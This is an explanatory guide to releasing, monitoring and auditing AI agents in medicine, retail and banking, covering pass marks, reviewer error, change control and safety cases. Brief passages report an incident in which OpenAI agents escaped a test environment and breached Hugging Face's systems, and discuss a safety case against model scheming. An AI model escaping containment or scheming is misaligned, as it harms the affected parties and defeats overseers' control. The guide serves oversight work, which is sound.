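In October 2026 Nolla Health began a Utah pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The AI works from photographs of the face and structured questions, and can choose only from approved creams and gels. It must refuse or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. A third company, Legion, has an agreement to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants.

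| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve first | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Required agreement with doctors | No figure in the agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed exclusion |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Regular sample |

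Nolla's figures of 100 and 500 come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and Legion's come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The two accounts of Nolla's stages don't fully match. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor approving each early prescription, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. The office describes two independent doctors, then weekly reviews, then a monthly audit of at least 10%. A company releasing an agent in stages needs one version of the rules that everybody uses.

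Nolla has the clearest rule for returning to an earlier stage. A critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns the whole service to full review by doctors. Nolla must report any of these events to the state within 24 hours. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

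Doctronic's early results would fail Legion's first pass mark at either 91% or the more generous 97%, and would meet Nolla's only at 97%. The comparison is rough, because a doctor who asks for a blood test hasn't necessarily found a mistake. Still, it is odd that the agreement with no pass mark is the one that includes blood thinners.

Federal law is a separate matter. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, July 2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before launch.

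### What 100 or 250 cases can show

Even if doctors find no serious errors in the cases they review, the true rate could be as high as the table below shows, with 95% confidence. These limits come from the rule of three from the testing stage. The last column applies them to a hypothetical service that issues 10,000 prescriptions a month.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors a month at that rate |
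|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

For acne creams, 100 cases may be a reasonable first step, because a typical mistake causes a sore face, the patient can stop using the cream, and doctors still check every prescription in the next stage. For blood thinners, a possible rate of 1.2% is far too high to justify dropping prior approval.

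These limits apply to the mix of cases that doctors reviewed, so Utah's change to separate drug groups matters. Under the old rule, a group that made up a tenth of renewals would have had about 25 reviewed cases, and a clean record in 25 cases is compatible with an error rate of 11%. The new rule has a weakness because it counts prescriptions rather than patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Two hundred and fifty prescriptions may therefore come from far fewer people, and a question that the AI fails to ask one patient could affect all of that patient's prescriptions.

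Pass marks are also less precise than they look, because chance affects the result. To exceed 98% agreement over 250 cases, Legion's AI can disagree in at most four. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine.

The count of reviewed cases should restart after any substantial change to the agent. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors considered many of its escalations too cautious. Cases reviewed before such a change would provide little evidence about the extra renewals it let through. The office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

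### AI Live Testing in Britain

Britain's FCA supports staged release in finance through AI Live Testing, a scheme for firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. The FCA announced the first cohort, which included Monzo, NatWest, Santander and Scottish Widows, in December 2025 and scheduled a second to start in April 2026. The firms' projects include debt resolution, financial advice, complaints, and help with spending and saving. Firms work with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, on how to test the whole system, including its monitoring and the people who oversee it.

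The FCA has not published case counts or pass marks like Utah's, so another bank can't copy its thresholds. The evaluation, due in early 2027, will be most useful if it includes error rates and the systems that firms held back, since a list of successful trials would not help anyone decide when an agent is ready for more autonomy.

### Whether the reviewers are really checking

All these staged release schemes depend on people noticing mistakes, and people often don't. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Each error got past most of the doctors, and between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor dealt with all four errors.

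Training doctors in AI may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Some saw suggestions from a language model that were deliberately wrong in three of six cases. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who saw only correct suggestions. Both studies were small and used invented patients. In practice, doctors may be more careful when a real person could come to harm, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

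The problem probably gets worse as the agent improves, because its errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved 400 correct refunds in a row is probably more likely to miss an incorrect one.

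This undermines agreement rates as a condition for moving up. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would give the agent 100% agreement and carry it past every pass mark in Utah. A deployer therefore has to measure the reviewers too, and can do so in several ways:

- Planted errors. These work as in the refund audit, except that software must block any that a reviewer approves. Airport security uses the same method, projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.
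- Blind decisions. For a random tenth of cases, the reviewer decides before seeing the agent's proposal. If she refuses 6% of those refunds but only 1% of the ones where she sees the proposal first, the proposal is swaying her.
- Time. A reviewer who approves a case in eight seconds has not read a file that takes a minute to read.
- Second reviews. Another person checks a random sample of approvals as well as the disputed cases.

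Suppose the shop plants 40 errors among 2,000 proposed refunds in a month, and its reviewers catch 26, or 65%. They also catch 13 of the agent's own errors. If those were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the agent made about 20 errors (13 ÷ 0.65), and seven wrong refunds reached customers. This estimate is rough, because with only 40 planted errors the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the shop will also underestimate how many wrong refunds it missed, so staff who have seen real mistakes should write the planted ones.

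If Utah's reviewers also caught only 65% of serious errors, finding none in 250 cases would be consistent with a serious error rate of up to about 1.8%, not 1.2%.

A second reviewer helps, but less than if the two reviewers missed errors independently. If each independently missed 35% of errors, both would miss only 12%. In practice, an error that is hard for one doctor to see is usually hard for another, and a second doctor who knows that a colleague has already approved the prescription may look less closely. The second reviewer should therefore assess the case without seeing the first one's verdict.

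## Monitoring the live agent and controlling changes

Once reviewers no longer check every case, the deployer needs other ways to tell whether the agent still works as well as it did at release. Its performance can change when customers ask about things the tests never covered, staff edit policies, or the model provider updates its software. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, notes that most testing before release happens in controlled settings that can't reproduce these conditions. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers but mainly lists gaps and open questions, so a deployer can't simply adopt a standard method.

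### What to watch

The table starts with outcomes for customers, followed by the agent's behaviour and the questions it receives.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Harm that customers noticed | Customers who never learned that the answer was wrong |
| Decisions that staff reverse | Mistakes in cases that reached a person | Mistakes in all other cases |
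| Reports of injury or loss | Serious harm | Harm that appears months later, or that nobody connects with the agent |
| Repeat contact | Problems that the agent closed without solving | Customers who gave up |
| Escalation rate | An agent that has become too cautious or too confident | Needless escalations that offset missed ones |
| Refusal rate | A fault that turns many customers away | Whether a particular refusal was right |
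| Rule breaches | Skipped confirmations, attempts to exceed a cap | Faults for which nobody wrote a rule |
| New kinds of question | Requests outside the intended use or the tests | Familiar questions whose right answer has changed |

Suppose an agent wrongly tells a customer that she can do nothing about a faulty lamp. She believes it and buys another. The shop's records show a closed conversation, no complaint and no repeat contact.

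Satisfaction scores probably won't reveal her case either. The technology company T-Tech replaced a scripted bot with an LLM agent that answers questions about referral bonuses. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which experts, who didn't know which system they were grading, found mistakes in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. Yet customers rated the agent slightly lower, at 4.38 against 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Customers rated only 8.8% of the agent's conversations.

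The shop can find some of these silent customers with code that checks every refusal against the order date and the product. The shop can also phone a random sample of customers two weeks later and ask what they understood and what they did next. Many won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest, but the calls reach people who would never have complained.

Complaint counts may also become harder to interpret. Addleshaw Goddard advises financial firms to prepare for more complaints written with AI, and to make sure they don't miss genuine harm among them.

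The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review of how financial firms track results for customers, criticises firms that used activity measures such as conversion rates as a stand-in for good outcomes. Many firms had also set alarm thresholds without being able to explain them. For an escalation rate, a shop can calculate a threshold. If 12% of 6,700 daily conversations normally go to a person (invented figures), the standard deviation due to chance alone is:

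> √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 6,700) ≈ 0.4 percentage points

A daily rate below 10.8% or above 13.2% is more than three standard deviations from normal and worth investigating. Mondays may differ from Sundays, so the shop should compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. A fall matters as much as a rise, because it may mean the agent has stopped recognising injuries.

### Random samples and targeted searches

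An invented British shop holds 200,000 conversations a month. A reader checks a random 1,000 of them and finds 10 errors, so the best estimate of the error rate is 1%. To find the range of true rates that fit this result, the shop can use Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations read, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

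The result is about 0.5% to 1.8%, or 1,100 to 3,700 faulty conversations a month. If the reader finds 14 errors next month, the agent hasn't necessarily got worse.

The width of the range depends on how many conversations the reader checks, and hardly at all on the total of 200,000. Checking four times as many conversations roughly halves the width. With 40 errors in 4,000 conversations, the range would be 0.7% to 1.4%.

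Random samples are of little use for finding rare, severe harms. Suppose that in one conversation in 20,000, a shop's agent carries on with a refund after a customer reports an electric shock. With 200,000 conversations a month, that happens about ten times a month, but a random sample of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of including a case. The shop would have to read about 60,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

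The shop should instead search all the conversations for words such as "shock", "burn" and "hospital", and for other warning signs. If the search flags 2,000 conversations, including eight of the ten serious cases, staff can read all 2,000 but won't know that two cases are missing. As a rough check, the shop can take serious cases it learned of in other ways, such as complaints, and count how many the search had flagged. This check probably overstates how well the search works, because customers who complain tend to describe their injury plainly.

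The shop also can't treat the error rate in flagged conversations as the overall rate, because flagged conversations are an unusual group. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 flagged conversations contain a mistake, a rate of 20%. If a random sample of 1,000 from the other 198,000 includes eight with errors, there are probably about 1,580 more among the unflagged conversations. The total is then roughly 1,980, or 1% of all conversations.

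An LLM judge can help the shop search more conversations for errors, but the shop still needs the random sample. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 labelled prompts. The judge detected about 55% of failures and raised false alarms about 5% of the time. The paper's main analysis had assumed 90% and 2%. If the invented shop's judge performed as it did in that test, staff would have to read about 11,400 flagged conversations to find 1,100 of the 2,000 errors. Newer models may well do better.

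### Error rates in live use

Few companies publish how often their live agents are wrong. T-Tech's experts found critical errors in 0.7% of the 722 conversation segments they reviewed (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). The company had set a limit of 5%, which seems generous because it would allow 10,000 critical errors a month at 200,000 conversations a month.

After the full release, reviewers recorded mistakes of any severity in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12%. This is higher than the 9.3% in the trial, but Stoianov and colleagues caution that the customers' requests and the review samples may have differed. The agent can only look things up, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that move money.

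In an earlier T-Tech trial, two versions of the agent closed 82% and 84% of conversations without staff, but experts found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's conversations and 0.9% of the second's.

The digital bank Nubank reports mainly on satisfaction and automation. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares five live agents with the bank's expert staff. Satisfaction was 1 to 10 points lower with four of the agents than with staff, and almost 24 points lower with the fifth, which handles overdue debt. These comparisons need care because, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, a company can raise an agent's satisfaction score by sending difficult cases to people.

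### Making a change

A deployer can use the same procedure whether it changes the model, the prompt (its standing instructions to the model), a tool or a document:

1. Pin every version. The deployer requests a model by its exact dated name, since a general name may start to point to a newer model. It numbers its own prompts, tools and documents, and records which combination is live.
2. Rerun the test set, changing one thing at a time where possible.
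3. Compare the results with those from the original release as well as the previous version. Otherwise, five changes that each cost half a percentage point could all pass.
4. Release the new version to a small random group of customers.
5. Keep the old combination ready, and practise switching back to it.

Being able to switch off parts of the agent separately helps with the last step. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a live customer service agent whose operators can turn individual search and formatting functions on or off. A change to a medical device may also need the regulator's prior agreement, unless the change falls within a plan cleared in advance, such as UpDoc's.

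A change can pass the tests and still do harm if the tests are too narrow. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. While investigating user complaints, the company removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after release.

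Two earlier changes had been causing problems since March. Each affected different users at different times, and at first Anthropic struggled to tell users' reports from normal variation in feedback. It now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's prompt. Changes that could reduce quality also get a waiting period and a gradual release.

Small drops are hard to detect. A shop needs about 1,060 separate conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the success rate from 95% to 92%. Using the same scenarios for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 930 (invented figures). If these were two unrelated sets of scenarios, the difference could easily be chance. But suppose both versions ran the same scenarios, and the new version fails 35 that the old one passed,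 and passes 15 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Staff should then read the 35 new failures, because a few clumsy replies matter much less than one refund to the wrong card.

An agent's results in live use can contradict its test results. At T-Tech, the version whose answers better matched the company's templates closed 79% of conversations without staff, compared with 84% for the version the company eventually chose. At Nubank, by contrast, versions with fewer failures in testing also tended to satisfy customers more.

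Nubank starts new versions with 1% to 5% of traffic. For the invented shop, 1% is 2,000 conversations a month. That is enough to detect a large jump in escalations within a week or two, but far too few to detect rare harms. The shop should assign the new version by customer, as T-Tech did, so that nobody switches versions between messages.

### When the provider changes or retires the model

A pinned model works only while the provider offers it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as a replacement. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, after only three months' notice, although it says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Preview models may get two weeks' notice.

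A model's retirement date can also depend on who hosts it. A reply to a developer's question on a Microsoft forum (Patel, 2026) gave 31 March 2026 as the end date for standard deployments of GPT-4o on Azure, more than nine months before OpenAI's own date for developers.

Switching to a better model can break an agent. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's information before it replied. The instructions didn't mention this step. GPT-4.1 had inferred it, but GPT-5 followed the instructions more literally. According to Gupta and colleagues, adding one instruction fixed this. The agent then did better than before in almost every test, though its replies were wordier. Nubank keeps separate baseline results for each model and runs all its tests before switching models.

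Once a provider retires a model, the deployer can no longer switch back to it. A shop that moves off GPT-5 on 10 December has one day to find a problem and switch back. It would do better to move months earlier, while both models are available, and to have a second model or enough staff as a fallback.

The deployer should also store its prompts and tests on its own systems. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted testing service and its stored prompts.

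A pinned model can get worse without any change to its name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software and servers that ran its models in August and September 2025. One fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and a later change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's tests and early releases to small groups missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes another fault from that period that lasted 56.5 hours.

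A deployer can send the live model a fixed set of questions every day to catch such faults, but this will miss small ones. Of 200 questions, one or two would have reached the wrong Sonnet 4 servers at first, and about 32 in the worst hour, so customers' reports are still useful. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same faulty server, so a few customers could have got bad answers throughout even when few requests were affected overall.

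### When something goes wrong

On 2 November, the invented British shop tells its agent to keep replies under 60 words. Until then, the agent had told customers whose lamps failed after 70 days that they were too late for an automatic refund but could have a repair or replacement. Now it often doesn't mention the repair or replacement. On 16 November, a reader finds one of these replies in the random sample.

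The manager on duty turns off the agent's answers about returns and sends those customers to staff. Orders and deliveries are unaffected, so the rest of the agent can keep running. If an agent were paying out money wrongly, waiting for a manager could be too slow. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends circuit breakers, which stop a process automatically when it passes a set limit, and written instructions for incidents such as data leaks and unsafe tool use.

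People must be available to take over an agent's work. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. ITPro reports that the bank credited the bot with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime, according to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*. The bank reversed the cuts within weeks and admitted its error to Information Age.

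IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna and Ford among other companies that have brought people back. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision. These studies cover more than customer service, and regret is an imprecise measure, but they are a good reason to keep experienced staff until the agent has been through a busy season and at least one incident.

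The shop next searches its audit trail for everyone the fault could have affected. It looks for all late-return conversations under the new prompt, because a search for the wording of the first bad reply would miss the others. It finds 1,240 customers, of whom 610 had a right to a repair or replacement that the agent never mentioned. Only nine had complained. (All these figures are invented.)

Staff write to all 610 customers and offer the repair or replacement without requiring a new claim. Those who have already bought another lamp can have their money back. A bank would have less choice, because the Consumer Duty requires a British financial firm that finds it has caused customers foreseeable harm to take appropriate action, including redress where appropriate, even if nobody complained.

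An ordinary shop usually has no regulator to notify about a wrong answer. If an incident exposes personal data, however, the shop generally has 72 hours under British and EU law to tell the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A British financial firm must also tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. The deployer should list these duties and deadlines in advance, because the clock may start before engineers have found the cause.

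The shop then removes the word limit and adds the 70-day lamp to its tests, along with other products, other dates and customers who ask only about a warranty. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of hidden failures in one live agent system, takes this approach much further, with 22 published incident analyses and 14 automated scanners.

A person should review each correction before it reaches the live agent, because a mistaken correction could cause another incident. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a system in which records of live conversations go into review queues and repeatable tests, and never directly change the rules or prompts.

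Finally, the shop has to check that the repair worked. The FCA describes a firm that agreed improvements to its customer support, including training and better escalation, but was later still passing customers between staff. So in December the shop reads 300 new conversations about late returns and phones some of the 610 customers to ask whether they now have a working lamp.

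## Assembling the evidence and having it checked by others

By the time an agent is live, its deployer has an intended use, a source register, an audit trail, test results and monitoring figures, usually scattered across several teams. A safety case combines them in one written argument that the agent is safe enough for its stated use. The author starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims, lists the evidence for each, and records the doubts, called defeaters, that could still prove it wrong. Specialists also ask for warrants, the reasons why a piece of evidence supports a claim.

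The top claim should be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. The claim is that the agent, including any updates, has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

Google DeepMind's case that its models could not scheme (secretly pursue aims of their own) had a vague top claim. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the claim referred to "Model X" and "Deployment Y", although the evidence applied only to particular model versions. The claim did not mention that the argument covered only severe harm. The reviewers also found evidence attached to claims with no explanation of why it supported them.

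### A safety case for a card dispute agent

Suppose the invented bank wants its agent to take reports of unauthorised debit card payments from American customers. The agent can open disputes but not close them. (All the figures are invented.) The top claim might read:

> From 1 February to 30 April 2027, version 12 of the agent will fail fewer than 1 in 100 of the signed-in customers who report an unauthorised debit card payment by chat. It fails a customer if it does not open a dispute, disputes the wrong payment or amount, or misstates the customer's rights.

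| Sub-claim | Evidence | Highest plausible failure rate | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a dispute for every such report | 3,000 simulated reports, 2 missed | 0.21% | Real customers may word their reports differently |
| The dispute names the right payment and amount | 3,000 simulated disputes, none wrong | 0.10% | Two payments to one shop can look alike |
| The agent states the customer's rights correctly | Staff read 600 replies and found no errors | 0.50% | Readers miss some errors |
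| The live agent is the one the bank tested | Pinned versions; fixed questions every day | None given | The provider's servers can develop faults |

The three rates add up to 0.81%, which is below the 1% in the top claim. Adding them is safe even if some failures overlap, because overlap only lowers the total. But each rate is a 95% confidence limit, so the bank can have only about 85% confidence that all three limits hold at once.

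An examiner should start with the simulated customers. The bank also tried the agent with 400 real people, and the agent missed none of their reports, but that result alone only puts the miss rate below 0.75%. If 0.75% replaces the simulation's 0.21%, the total rises to 1.35% and the top claim no longer follows. The bank would need either a test on more than 750 real people with no missed reports or a good reason to trust the simulation.

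The examiner should also ask what share of the errors planted in replies the staff caught. If they caught only half, the 0.50% becomes 1%, which uses up the whole allowance.

The bank's method of counting reports is another weak point. If it counts only the chats that the agent labelled as disputes, it leaves out every report the agent missed. The examiner should ask for a random sample of all chats and look for cases where a customer wrote something like "what's this $240?" and the bank opened no dispute.

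The top claim also needs to be challenged. At 5,000 reports a month, a 1% failure rate means failing 50 customers a month, some of whom could lose money. Somebody should have signed off on that number. The bank should also have a way to find those customers before its ten business days to investigate run out, but this case has no sub-claim that it does.

### Who can check it

People who write a safety case for their own system are trying to show that it is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this motivated reasoning and warns that developers may choose tests that are less likely to reveal the danger. At the bank, that could mean testing mostly with customers who use the word "dispute".

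A separate team inside the bank can catch such choices early. It needs a working copy of the agent, the full test transcripts, and freedom to write its own scenarios. The team has little independence if it reports to the executive who promised the launch date. It is harder to ignore if it can block the release. Appointing one colleague as the official critic may not help much. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites experiments in which assigned devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not authentic or others saw it as a formality.

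Internal audit normally reports to a committee of the board. It needs read access to the audit trail and the card system's own records, and it must choose for itself which cases to examine. It loses independence if it helped to design the controls, or if the product team can edit the logs. In the identity-check system that Guda and colleagues described, internal audit found the outdated policy that monitoring had missed.

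An outside assessor needs the same access, plus a contract that lets it send unedited findings to the board. The bank chooses the assessor, pays it and sets its scope, so an assessor that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and restrictions on selling other services. It also acknowledges that excluding every expert with industry ties could leave too few qualified auditors.

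A regulator can demand records by law, and a bank can't replace it with a friendlier one during an examination. But it has few specialists and mostly sees documents the bank has prepared. Some regulators, including Britain's FCA, must also consider economic growth.

#### How much access an outsider needs

What an outside auditor needs depends on what it is trying to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries and the auditor's size. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access did in measuring how differently a model treated two groups, but internal access was decisive for catching a developer who reported the model's response to a different input.

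Both experiments used simple classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to agents. But they suggest that a bank could give an assessor enough conversations to compare customer groups, even if the model provider reveals nothing about the model's internals.

#### Grading independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three is the grade for the whole audit. If a bank hires an outside firm and gives it logs protected by an outside witness, the audit earns a 2 on the first question and about a 2 on the third. But if the firm uses the model that runs the agent to grade the agent's conversations, the audit gets a 0 on the second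 question and therefore a 0 overall.

The reason for such a harsh rule is that similar models tend to miss the same faults. If n auditors' misses have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth:

> Independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, nine auditors count as only 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more auditors cannot raise that figure above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which the votes of nine LLM judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

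They also calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on two values they assumed, so it is not a measurement. Their finding that such an audit would reveal nothing in half of the fault classes depends on the model but not on those values.

Protected evidence can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a set of web records in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. Each of these records could be authentic and still cover only part of a page. For every record, an auditor should therefore ask whether the observation finished, which cases the record was drawn from, and which cases were left out.

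### What the certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning a firm's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. A certifier checks whether the firm has these procedures and follows them. A bank could be certified even if its agent missed one dispute in ten, provided the bank had followed its own process for accepting that risk.

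AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, created by a company that was founded to insure them. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the scheme combines adversarial testing with an audit of governance, policies and operational controls. Sensiba, which sells these audits, adds that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for help with certification, reports 51 requirements, a yearly review of controls and technical tests at least every quarter.

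This scheme examines the agent much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it has gaps. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which system to put forward. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and the company behind the scheme accredits the auditors itself. Resistance to hostile prompts is also little evidence that the agent will open a dispute for an honest customer. A bank should check that the certified agent has the same tools as the one it is buying, and ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

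The US standards institute NIST does not offer a certificate for agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Pillsbury (2026) thinks the resulting standards could later affect procurement and supervision, and notes that NIST planned listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, including in finance.

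In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise how organisations test their generative AI systems through benchmarks and deliberate attacks, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

| Scheme | What it examines | Does anyone test the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The firm's management system | No |
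| AIUC-1 | The firm's controls and a chosen agent | Yes, at least quarterly |
| NIST's agent initiative | Nothing; it supports standards and research | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 (proposed) | Nothing yet; it would set test methods | Whoever applies it would |
| Singapore's tester accreditation | The competence of testing firms | Not for the accreditation itself |

### Singapore's pilot and what followed

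The most detailed public account of outside testing is the *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency. Between February and May 2025, the foundation paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The report covers hospitals, banks and an airport, among others. Only five of the applications served the public and only three used a model to direct an agent's steps, so the pilot is more informative about chatbots and staff tools than about agents that move money.

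Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, but two used tens or hundreds of thousands. The most common problem was finding or creating suitable test data, which affected 13 of the 17 tests. In four tests, the testers couldn't see enough of what happened inside the application.

Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends how to follow up each patient. The testing firm, Softserve, did more than compare the final recommendation with an expert's. It also checked the facts that the model had extracted, then ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can therefore tell whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The bank could do the same by checking separately which payment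 the agent identified and what it did next.

At Changi Airport, one firm made thousands of attempts to attack the visitor chatbot, and another simulated unusual travellers. They also measured how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), which covers the test of a public health chatbot, found fixed test sets inadequate for an application that depends so much on context.

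The organisers chose not to ask for the test results, so the pilot offers methods and lessons but no failure rates. It also doesn't show whether outside testing found faults that the deployers had missed.

The statistics in the evidence also need checking. To have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts. In a guest column, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts have only a 63% chance of producing the failure even once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

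A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation (2026). The latest group included a retail chatbot that answers only from approved company FAQs. Testing can last up to three months and leads to a case study, but the sandbox does not grant regulatory approval.

Singapore has also begun to accredit testing firms. Accreditation under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lasts 12 months and shows that a firm is competent to test for a documented set of risks. Under the programme's terms, an assessment doesn't cover later changes to the AI system or risks from connecting it to other companies' software. A bank that updates its prompt every fortnight could therefore, within days of the report, be running a version that the assessment doesn't cover.

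### Evidence about a model the deployer did not build

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes empirical evidence, which comes from testing a model's behaviour, from mechanistic evidence, which explains that behaviour. A deployer that buys access to a model, such as a bank, can usually collect only empirical evidence because it can test the model but can't inspect its internals.

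A contract can require the provider to give notice of model changes, grant access to test results, report incidents and keep a named version available until a set date. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small retailer will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.

Many providers also publish system cards, which report their own tests of a new model. From these the bank can learn how often known attacks succeed, or how readily the model makes false claims. But the provider chooses the tests and runs them without the bank's prompt, tools and documents. The bank should also check that the tested configuration is the one it will use, since safety filters can reroute requests to an older model, as happened in Anthropic's coding tests.

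Confidential filings, such as the FDA's proposed master file, would help a regulator more than a deployer, because the deployer would know that a file existed but not what was in it.

Outside investigators can get very little access even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

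The bank should therefore write its safety case so that as little as possible depends on the model. For example, if the card system supplies the amount of each payment, the model can't change it. The safety case should list any remaining claims about the model as assumptions, each with an owner and an event that reopens the case, such as a new model version or an incident at the provider.

### Whether safety cases are only paperwork

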